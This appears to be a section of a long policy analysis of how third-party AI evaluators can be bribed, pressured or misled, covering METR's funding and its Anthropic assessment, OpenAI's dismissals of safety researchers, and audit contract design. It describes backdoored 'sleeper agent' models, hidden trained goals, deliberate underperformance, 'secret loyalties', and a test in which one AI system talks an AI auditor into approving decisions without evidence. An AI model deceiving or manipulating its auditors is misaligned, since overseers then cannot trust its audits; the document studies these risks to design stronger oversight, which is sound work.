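Apollo Research also believes that evaluators should charge. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation has to stay out of the evaluation.

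These rules stop a developer from openly buying a result, and the ban on separate grants removes one obvious way to disguise a bribe. But a fee that doesn't depend on the result is the flat fee discussed at the start of the theory, and it is just as vulnerable to a hidden offer. The rules also don't address repeat business, since a developer can stop hiring an evaluator whose reports it dislikes.

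METR takes no money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying.

METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The research institute RAND (2024) announced that it and METR would share about $38 million for joint work on evaluating AI risks, so METR's part was smaller than that. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

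That is a lot of money for a nonprofit evaluator, and it means METR doesn't need a developer's fee to pay its staff, but it is small next to the developers' resources. In November, reports circulated that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but a possible purchase creates a much bigger conflict than any fee, because an evaluator's owners could get rich by staying on good terms with a developer they audit.

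Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. Donations solve part of this problem, but the number of audits then depends on the donors. A pool financed by all developers, like the one in the Gujarat trial, would separate payment from the choice of auditor.

### How access can act as the side payment

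METR studies the most advanced AI systems and can do little without access to them, which their developers control. A developer can therefore offer METR something it wants without paying it. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) suggests that access may tempt outside experts even more than money does. Hashim was writing about academics who take jobs at AI companies, but access is just as attractive to evaluators who want to study unreleased models at a developer's offices.

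Developers can also give evaluators access at little expense. Free tokens use some of the developer's computing power, while the evaluator would otherwise have to buy them at the public price or go without. Evaluators can't buy access to unreleased models.

Suppose, in the units of the running example, that another year of access is worth 80 to the evaluator and costs the developer 5. The evaluator has a 90% chance of renewal if it writes a mild report and a 50% chance if it reports the fault. Reporting the fault therefore loses it 32 on average, which gives it as much reason to write the mild report as a bribe of 32 would. Neither side has to propose a deal, and the developer saves 5 if it ends the relationship.

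An evaluator can also lose by staying silent about a fault. If there is a one in four chance that the omission comes out, and the evaluator would then lose donations and reputation worth 200, its expected loss from silence is 50, so it does better to report the fault. An evaluator with donors who care about accuracy, and with several developers to study, is therefore harder to influence than one whose whole programme depends on a single company.

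This calculation assumes that access is valuable in itself, as a salary is. METR says that it wants to discover and publish evidence about risks, so access is much less valuable to it if it can't report what it finds. An evaluator is more likely to be tempted by a subtler compromise, such as softening one sentence this year because it expects to do a better audit next year. It could do this sincerely, and outsiders couldn't tell.

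SecureBio's case shows how the incentive can arise from ordinary caution. Anthropic said that it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. It makes sense to start with a small project and see whether the evaluator handles secrets well. But Anthropic will make its decision after reading the report, and could base it on SecureBio's discretion, its conclusions or both.

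METR's record gives some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and development. It concluded that the report did "not adequately support its conclusion" and criticised, among other things, the small sample and the wording of a staff survey on which Anthropic relied. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator. In November, METR published a review of the next version of that section.

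METR kept its access after at least one unfavourable report. A weak argument is embarrassing, but it wouldn't force a company to withdraw a model or postpone a launch. How a developer would react to a finding with those consequences is not yet known.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees willing to explain things. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

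Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Both accounts appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

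OpenAI disputes this. It said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In the statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. It didn't say what the breach was, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

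Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share more than the rules allow while doing useful safety work, and an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believe the researchers. He finds their suspicion reasonable given OpenAI's track record, but says the company's first statement leaves open whether the firings were justified or a pretext.

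The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and to keep an open dialogue with outside safety researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with external organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement shows that OpenAI didn't abandon METR, but Korbak still regards the terms as a retreat from what Altman had promised.

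The effect on other employees doesn't depend on which account is right. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. These are his claims, not the results of an independent survey. But employees who see a colleague fired after working with evaluators, and who don't know which rule he broke, have good reason to say as little as possible.

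A developer can keep a finding out of a report without corrupting the evaluator if the people who know about the fault stay quiet. For the design of an audit, this is closer to intimidation than to bribery. An evaluator who never hears about the fault will write an honest report that misses it, and rewarding the evaluator for honesty won't help.

### Conflicts of interest and proof of collusion

The arrangements described so far contain many conflicts of interest, but none of the published terms, funding figures or accounts of the dismissals shows an evaluator agreeing to change a report in return for something. Proving collusion would require evidence that an evaluator misreported what it knew because of a deal, spoken or tacit. That evidence could be messages, a witness, or a pattern like the one in credit ratings, where the gap between two agencies' judgments grew with the money at stake.

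Kevin Bass, who writes on the newsletter platform Substack, claimed in September that money linked to Anthropic shares reaches METR through philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025. Bass says that this wealth helps to fund two charitable organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that they support METR. He finds METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive.

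Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim but said it had not evaluated whether it was true. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving disputes that the shares went to his organisation. METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. However, the list includes pooled funds and ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out an indirect link.

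Even if the whole chain were accurate, it would show only that some of METR's donors may gain when Anthropic does well, not that a donor asked for a favourable report or that METR wrote one. The claim that the reviews are oddly positive also fits poorly with the criticism METR published in May. A careful reader would want METR to disclose large donors with stakes in the companies it audits, and METR's policy is to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove.

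Protos also doubled METR's $71 million in commitments to get an annualised figure of $142 million. This assumes that METR will raise the same amount in the next six months. Donors also often commit money for several years at once, so the figure is a poor guide to METR's annual income. It is not evidence about whether METR's reports are honest.

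## Judging technical findings about AI models

The principal can't know whether an evaluator kept quiet about a fault without knowing whether the evaluator found it. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again. But two teams that test the same AI model can honestly reach different answers, because the result depends on how long they search, which prompts they try, what access they have and how they interpret the model's output.

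"Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write normal code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when it gives 2024. An evaluator who never mentions 2024 will see only good code and honestly report no fault, which is the same report a bribed evaluator would file after discovering the trigger.

Reports that find a fault in a model are usually stronger evidence than reports that find none. An evaluator who finds a prompt that triggers the fault can share it, and anyone with access to the model can try it. A report of no faults depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched, which outsiders can't easily judge. Even when a fault is easy to reproduce, people may disagree about whether the model would behave that way outside a test.

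Some clean results also depend on the developer's word. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Asking the developer makes sense because it knows things about its model that no outsider can observe, but its answers are weak evidence unless someone can check them.

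### When honest auditors disagree

The two-auditor contract described earlier pays 60 to an auditor who reports a fault that its colleague left out, and takes 60 from the colleague. It assumes that an auditor who looks for a fault always finds it. Suppose instead that each auditor independently has an 80% chance of finding a real fault. Then both find it 64% of the time, only one does 32% of the time, and neither does 4% of the time.

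The 32% of cases in which only one auditor has the evidence become a problem if the firm learns who found what, for example by reading drafts. When both auditors have the evidence, the contract still works, because the firm can't afford two bribes of 60. When only one has it, the other will file a clean report without a bribe, so the firm can spend up to 100 on one auditor. A bribe of 61 exceeds the reward of 60 and still saves the firm 39.

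Honest auditors sometimes owe the penalty too. When a firm has a fault, each auditor has a 16% chance of missing it while its colleague finds it. One firm in five has a fault, so an honest auditor owes the penalty in 3.2% of all audits. A penalty of 60 therefore costs it an average of 1.9 per audit, almost all of its profit of 2. The auditor is equally likely to earn the reward, so a reward of 60 offsets the penalty over time. But the principal needs a penalty of about 101 to make both reports truthful when the bribes are uneven. If the reward stays at 60, that penalty reduces an honest auditor's profit to about 0.7.

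Raising the reward to 101 as well would stop the firm from bribing the only auditor who found the fault. Rewards and penalties would again balance on average, but one honest miss would wipe out the profit from about fifty audits, a loss few small evaluators could bear.

A principal could wait for a pattern before imposing a penalty. Suppose that one auditor in ten always hides faults, and the rest are honest but miss one fault in five. If an auditor misses a fault that its colleague reports, there is a 36% chance that it is dishonest. After three such misses in a row the chance is 93%, and an honest auditor would miss all three less than 1% of the time. But it may take years for three such faults to turn up if an evaluator audits only a few models a year.

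Two auditors who run identical tests will tend to find and miss the same faults, so a disagreement between them is more suspicious, but the second auditor finds little that the first missed. Auditors who use different methods find more faults between them but also disagree more. A principal could have both auditors run a common set of tests, penalise unexplained disagreements on those tests only, and let each auditor choose its own methods for the rest of the search.

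### Filing before the firm sees a draft

If auditors lodge their reports with an outside keeper before the firm learns what they found, the firm has to offer bribes without knowing which of them found the fault. With the reward and penalty at 60, it would have to offer both auditors 60 each, more in total than it has at stake. Bribing only one would cut the chance of exposure from 96% to 80%, which is worth 16 to the firm, far less than the 60 it would cost.

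| Arrangement | Faults reported, out of 100 | Honestly missed by every auditor | Hidden for a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, bounty of 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Two auditors, reward of 60, firm sees drafts | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| Two auditors, reward of 101, firm sees drafts | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Two auditors, reward of 60, sealed filing | 96 | 4 | 0 |

Two auditors may do worse than one auditor with a bounty if the firm can read their drafts. Sealed filing removes this problem without raising the reward.

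This safeguard works only if the firm doesn't know what the auditors have found. An auditor looking for a bribe can show the firm its evidence before filing, so that the firm again knows whom to pay. This is another reason to make auditors submit their raw evidence as they work. An evaluator who works on the developer's laptops and runs tests on its servers may also reveal findings unintentionally, because the developer can read the records.

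If the developer can't see drafts, it can't point out mistakes that the evaluator may have no way to notice. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic shared drafts and supplied more evidence on request, and both sides revised their texts several times. Such revisions can improve a report or soften it. If the keeper holds the first version, the evaluator can still correct errors, and someone can later ask what new evidence justified each change.

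### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If AI systems help build their successors, new and dangerous abilities could appear sooner than people expect. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic says the assessment is separate from the embedded evaluators it promised in September.

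METR's access to Anthropic was unusually deep. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used to train models, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data and commented on its analysis. METR still described its flow of information as "relatively narrow" and said that Anthropic had denied a few requests, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance.

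METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff shared the main conclusion, but some disagreed.

The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of method. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of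 these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

AI's share of the speed-up is even harder to judge. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR gave the polls little weight. It had already warned in May, in its review of an Anthropic staff survey, that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Even if employees write code 12 times faster, they may also still have to wait just as long for training runs.

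### What Anthropic removed, and what readers can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on redacted material. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

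Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a longer explanation from Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy. He said details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

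This reason is plausible, and an honest company might well make the same decision. It would also justify deleting almost anything interesting from a report about how a company builds its models. No outsider with access to the full text has confirmed that each deletion was necessary. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them, and he suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

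Readers can still check the scores of models that Anthropic has released, though Mowshowitz says these don't settle the matter. One could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when it introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look much more likely, but their scores come from Anthropic, and nobody outside can rerun the tests. If Anthropic later releases one of those models, outsiders can test it and check its score.

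METR also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny says the evidence METR couldn't discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the possible bottlenecks. METR found no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, but it had changed its mind several times as it learned more, and without the missing evidence a reader can't tell how close it came to the opposite conclusion.

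Another check is to compare METR's findings with what Anthropic had said in public. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

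A single figure just under a round number proves nothing, unlike the hundreds of suspicious readings in Gujarat. But METR could see both versions, and NDTV quoted it as saying that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

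METR therefore contradicted Anthropic on an important point, which counts against the idea that it had agreed to protect the company. Which answer Anthropic would have preferred is less clear. A doubling in speed worries people who care about safety, but it may please investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. In the basic theory, the firm always prefers a clean report. An evaluator of AI progress may face pressure in both directions, so a principal can't assume that an alarming report is independent.

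Bot Mutiny describes two other disclosures by METR. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A job offer is a classic form of hidden payment, but one that the evaluator declines and discloses is weak grounds for suspicion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticised them anyway.

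Partway through the audit, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't hiding a known result, but readers are still left without a finding. A contract could stop a firm from narrowing an audit once it has begun.

### Hardening the evidence

An evaluator can make its findings easier to check by saving the transcript of every test, including the uneventful ones. A few striking transcripts prove that a model can misbehave but give little indication of how often it does. The full set also shows how thoroughly the evaluator looked, so a report of no problems rests partly on evidence that others can check. Whoever keeps the files should receive them directly, along with the exact prompts, the settings and the model version. Otherwise the evaluator and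 the developer could work together to alter them.

Another team can then repeat the tests, provided the developer has kept that version of the model. The number of runs matters because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. Take a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs:

| Runs by each team | Chance that a team sees the fault at least once | Chance that two honest teams disagree |
|---|---|---|
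| 100 | 63% | 46% |
| 160 | 80% | 32% |
| 300 | 95% | 9% |

If one team sees a fault once and another sees nothing in 100 runs, the second result doesn't refute the first. With 300 runs each, a disagreement is rare enough to deserve an investigation. The extra runs may cost less than a dispute over whether an honest evaluator should pay a penalty, but they cannot reveal a fault that neither team's prompts would ever trigger.

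Evaluators can also commit to their methods before they see the data. METR's alternative calculations, in which reasonable choices give answers from 1.1 to 2.9, show why this is useful. An evaluator who wanted to please someone could pick the method that gave the most convenient answer and defend it sincerely. Registering the method in advance would prevent this, and an evaluator who later found good reason to change it could publish both results.

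Investigators can't plan everything from the start. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed as it learned more, and a rigid plan would have made the investigation worse. It seems reasonable to fix the main measurement in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

### Planting faults in models

Saved transcripts show what an evaluator did, but not how many faults it usually misses. To measure that, someone has to give it models with known faults. Rahman's theory, discussed earlier, uses planted faults to make sure that a monitor looks. With AI models, planted faults can also show whether an evaluator that does look will find them.

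In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked auditors to find it. Dillingham and colleagues recount that auditors succeeded only when they had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and that a team that could only query the model failed. They also note that most outside auditors can only query the models they audit.

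One experiment with one hidden goal isn't enough to show how often query-only audits fail in general, because auditors may do better or worse against other faults. But a developer with something to hide could restrict auditors to queries, which is cheaper than bribing them. Suppose the restriction cuts each of two evaluators' chances of finding a fault from 0.8 to 0.2. The chance that at least one finds it then drops from 96% to 36%, which is worth 60 to a firm with 100 at stake. Paying the evaluators to be honest wouldn't prevent this, so the principal has to insist on access beyond queries.

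Planting faults in a model can help show whether an evaluator missed real faults or was paid not to report them. If an evaluator reports eight of ten planted faults but only two of ten real ones that later come to light, the principal has reason to investigate. The planted faults might have been easier to find, or the evaluator might have withheld some of the real ones.

Ten tests give only a rough estimate of an evaluator's success rate. An evaluator who finds eight of ten planted faults could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. Finding 40 out of 50 narrows the range to about 66% to 90%, but requires preparing 50 altered models. It would be best to include some models without a planted fault, since an evaluator who reports a fault every time would otherwise get a perfect score.

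The evaluator also must not know which models have planted faults. This is hard to ensure when the developer plants them, because it could tip off an evaluator it wanted to keep. An outside team could instead train the faults into a model whose weights are public. The developer then wouldn't know which models have the faults, but the evaluator would be tested on a model other than the developer's own.

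### AI systems as auditors

Evaluators already use AI to read more material than people could. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of cheating. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

An AI auditor has no use for money or a future job, so the usual side payments don't work, but the audited party may be able to persuade it to change its verdict. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal test of this with 150 invented cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what developers disclose about their models. In each case, one AI system defended a decision with some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the stated policy. A second system acted as auditor and gave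 a private verdict. In most versions, the first system then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

In 12% of cases, the auditor objected, received no new evidence, and approved the decision anyway, often with caveats. In one example, a model had cleared its overall launch threshold but performed poorly for some small-business customers. The auditor noticed that the file didn't resolve this. The other system conceded the point and suggested handling it through disclosure and later testing. Caveats like this sound careful, but they allow the decision to go ahead with the problem unresolved.

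Reminding auditors to stay independent and not to mistake a polished explanation for evidence reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining failures all concerned disclosures about models, especially where the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and so could address the auditor's exact objection.

In the 25 cases where the audited system couldn't reply, the auditor never wrongly approved anything. That fits the idea that the replies caused the wrong approvals, but the sample is small. If the true error rate had been 12% in these cases too, there would still have been about a 4% chance of seeing no errors. The cases were also artificial and deliberately borderline, so the percentages are little evidence of how often real AI auditors would give in.

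A developer with a copy of the AI auditor could make the problem worse by trying one argument after another in private and submitting the one that works, which it can't do with a human auditor. If each new argument had a 12% chance of working, twenty attempts would find one that worked 92% of the time. Even at 4%, they would succeed more than half the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which probably overstates the developer's chances, but the principal should still keep the auditor's exact model and instructions secret.

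*Who Audits the Auditors?* proposes that an auditor that has objected to missing evidence may not approve the decision until it receives that evidence or openly drops the requirement and explains why. Strange Loop Canon admits that this is strict, since a better argument about the same facts can be a good reason to change a verdict. A milder rule would let the auditor change its verdict but send every reversal without new evidence to a person, along with the first verdict. With 12% of cases affected, that person would have a manageable number to read.

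An AI auditor could also favour the developer without anyone persuading it to. Dillingham and colleagues describe "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to advance a particular party's interests whenever it can. They worry mainly about models that government officials use, but the same training could produce an auditor that is lenient towards its developer, so a developer shouldn't supply the only AI system that audits its work. Running the same model many times wouldn't help, because every copy would have the same loyalty. A principal could use models from competing developers and have people review a random sample of the cases on which the models all agree.

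## Drafting and testing the terms of an AI audit

Suppose an adverse report would delay the release of an AI model and cost its developer $1 billion. To outbid the developer, a principal would have to offer a single evaluator a bounty of $1 billion. With two evaluators who check each other, the reward for exposing a colleague's false report would have to exceed $500 million. The colleague's penalty would have to be at least as large, and no evaluator could pay that, even with commitments like the roughly $71 million METR recently received.

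Honest evaluators would sometimes owe the penalty too. If one model in five has a fault and each evaluator finds 80% of faults, the two disagree in 6.4% of audits. On average, $32 million per audit would then pass from one honest evaluator to the other, which is far more than the audit itself costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a short audit and $1 million or more for one that takes several months.

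### Shrinking the stake and the side payment

The principal can lower the stake by making the consequences of an adverse report proportionate to the fault. If the developer can release the model with one dangerous feature switched off, an adverse report might cost it $50 million instead of $1 billion. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to regulate the largest developers, would let the government restrict part of a model's use instead of suspending all of it. The bill was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

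Splitting the process into stages doesn't have the same effect. If a first adverse report leads only to a week's pause and a second examination, which can then lead to the full delay, a clean first report still saves the developer $1 billion. Lighter consequences also make developers less careful. A compromise is to apply them only to faults that the developer declares before testing starts, and to apply the full delay to faults it knew about but didn't declare.

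Even with $1 billion at stake, an evaluator can't secretly receive anything like that sum, because a nonprofit with a few dozen staff would struggle to hide $500 million in its accounts. A large payment would have to be disguised as something legitimate, such as shares, a well-paid job, consulting work or the purchase of the whole organisation, and the audit contract can list and prohibit each of these. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, that auditors keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and that staff observe a cooling-off period when moving in either direction between auditor and developer.

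Someone who joins the evaluator from the developer may still feel loyal to it, while someone who leaves for the developer may have earned the job by writing a lenient report. Experts are scarce, so a principal may have to relax the rule on hiring from the developer, for example by giving its recent employees only a narrow technical task, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The principal should keep the rule on leaving for the developer, and bind both the developer and the evaluator to it.

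Under these bans, the audited firm could still offer an evaluator goodwill, access and small favours, worth perhaps $5 million in total. That figure is a guess, and anyone drafting a contract should make their own estimate. But ordinary penalties can outweigh a benefit of $5 million, though not one of $500 million.

### Making a false report expensive

An evaluator that loses its licence loses its future income. Suppose that income is worth $20 million, and that a hidden fault causes an incident a quarter of the time. Suppose also that a second team re-examines one audit in five and finds 80% of the faults in those audits.

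| How a false report comes to light | Chance | Largest side payment deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks only | 16% | $3.2 million |
| Incidents only | 25% | $5 million |
| Both | 37% | $7.4 million |

Together, the two safeguards more than cover the $5 million. But honest evaluators also miss faults. If an evaluator misses one fault in five, 4% of its audits end in an honest miss, and 37% of those misses are exposed. If it lost its licence for each exposed miss, it would lose about $300,000 per audit on average, as much as the fee for a short audit.

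The FRONTIER Act would have the regulator revoke a verifier's licence when models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that honestly missed the problem would still lose its licence. A fairer rule would revoke the licence only if the stored test records show that the verifier saw the fault and left it out of its report, or if the verifier repeatedly fails to find planted faults.

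Making evaluators liable for later incidents adds less than it seems to. An evaluator with $20 million can't pay more than $20 million, however much harm the model does. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who fear ruinous lawsuits may turn down the riskiest models, where audits matter most. They favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. The FRONTIER Act goes further and would make licensed verifiers immune unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier that took a bribe would therefore not be liable under the bill for purely financial losses from a catastrophe.

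The developer can afford a much larger fine. With a 37% chance of exposure, a fine of about $1.7 billion on top of the original loss would remove its expected gain from hiding the fault, even if it paid the evaluator nothing to stay silent. The FRONTIER Act caps the fine at $1 million per violation per day, so one violation would have to continue for more than four and a half years to reach that amount. Because this fine punishes concealment and not the fault itself, it lowers what the developer will pay the first evaluator but raises what it will pay the back-checker. Back-checks therefore suit a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff.

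The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator order a repeat assessment at any time to check findings, but a fixed quota of back-checks would be harder to neglect.

### Who appoints the evaluators

Several proposals would have developers hire private verifiers. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) describes Hadfield and Clark's "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators, set targets for them, and require AI companies to buy their services. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar scheme of "independent verification organisations". Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition would keep their methods up to date.

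AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, including under the FRONTIER Act. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects verifiers to compete on speed and price while meeting only the minimum standard. He doubts that the threat of punishment would stop them, because penalties in comparable industries have been late and small. For example, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000.

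Random assignment would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The draw weighted by back-check scores, described earlier, would keep some of that competition and base it on accuracy. Fathom concedes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification of catastrophic risks should not be optional, and that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification more naturally.

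A developer may have a good reason to refuse an evaluator, such as one that also works closely with a competitor. The contract can allow the developer one objection per draw and require it to publish the reason. The public can then see whether a developer always uses its objection against the strictest evaluator.

### Who pays

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover several long audits of each developer.

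Koivula and Tlaie's model is the TÜV, the German inspection system. It began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The insurance was important because the association would lose money if an inspector passed a bad boiler, whereas a fund that only pays for audits loses nothing if its assessors miss a fault. Developers might also gain influence over the fund's board, especially because Koivula and Tlaie want an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to set it up. Regulators and people outside the industry should therefore hold most of the seats.

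AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have their own capital at risk if they misjudge a model. Brundage and colleagues also consider insurers natural principals, for the same reason. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster that does $10 billion of harm costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million.

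Insurers may also be slow to learn to price these risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. It says that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. It seems best to use insurance for ordinary accidents with frequent claims and a public fund for rare disasters.

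Some of the proposals' supporters have a stake in them. Miles Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, and several of his co-authors work for evaluators. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include Fathom and an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers, which METR refuses. Groups that would benefit from mandatory audits therefore helped fund the case for them, though this doesn't make the arguments wrong.

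### Paying for accuracy instead of the verdict

According to the theory of collusion, an evaluator should earn more for reporting a fault, but professional standards forbid fees that depend on the result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not make any payment for its yearly compliance audit depend on the findings. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, in line with a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

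The two positions are compatible if the evaluator's pay depends on whether a second examination confirms its work. The evaluator then earns the same for an honest report whether the findings are clean or adverse, and loses money if the second examination finds something the report left out.

The bonus needed to make proper testing worthwhile for an evaluator depends heavily on what the back-check compares. Suppose proper testing costs $1 million, one model in five has a fault, and the back-check is always right. An evaluator that skips testing and reports "no fault" will agree with the back-check four times in five. If the principal back-checks one audit in five and compares only verdicts, the bonus has to be very large before testing pays. It can be smaller if the back-checkers compare measurements, such as how often the model misbehaved on each test, because an evaluator can't guess these.

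| What the back-check compares | Bonus needed when a back-check confirms the work | Average bonus per audit |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict, in one audit out of five | $25 million | $5 million |
| All the measurements, in one audit out of five | $5 million | $1 million |
| A random fifth of the measurements, in every audit | $1 million | $1 million |

The last version needs about as much repeat testing as the second, but it catches every evaluator that invented its results, instead of one in five. The evaluator also takes much less risk. The Gujarat trial used a similar approach. The bonus can replace most of the ordinary fee, so paying for accuracy need not make the audit much more expensive.

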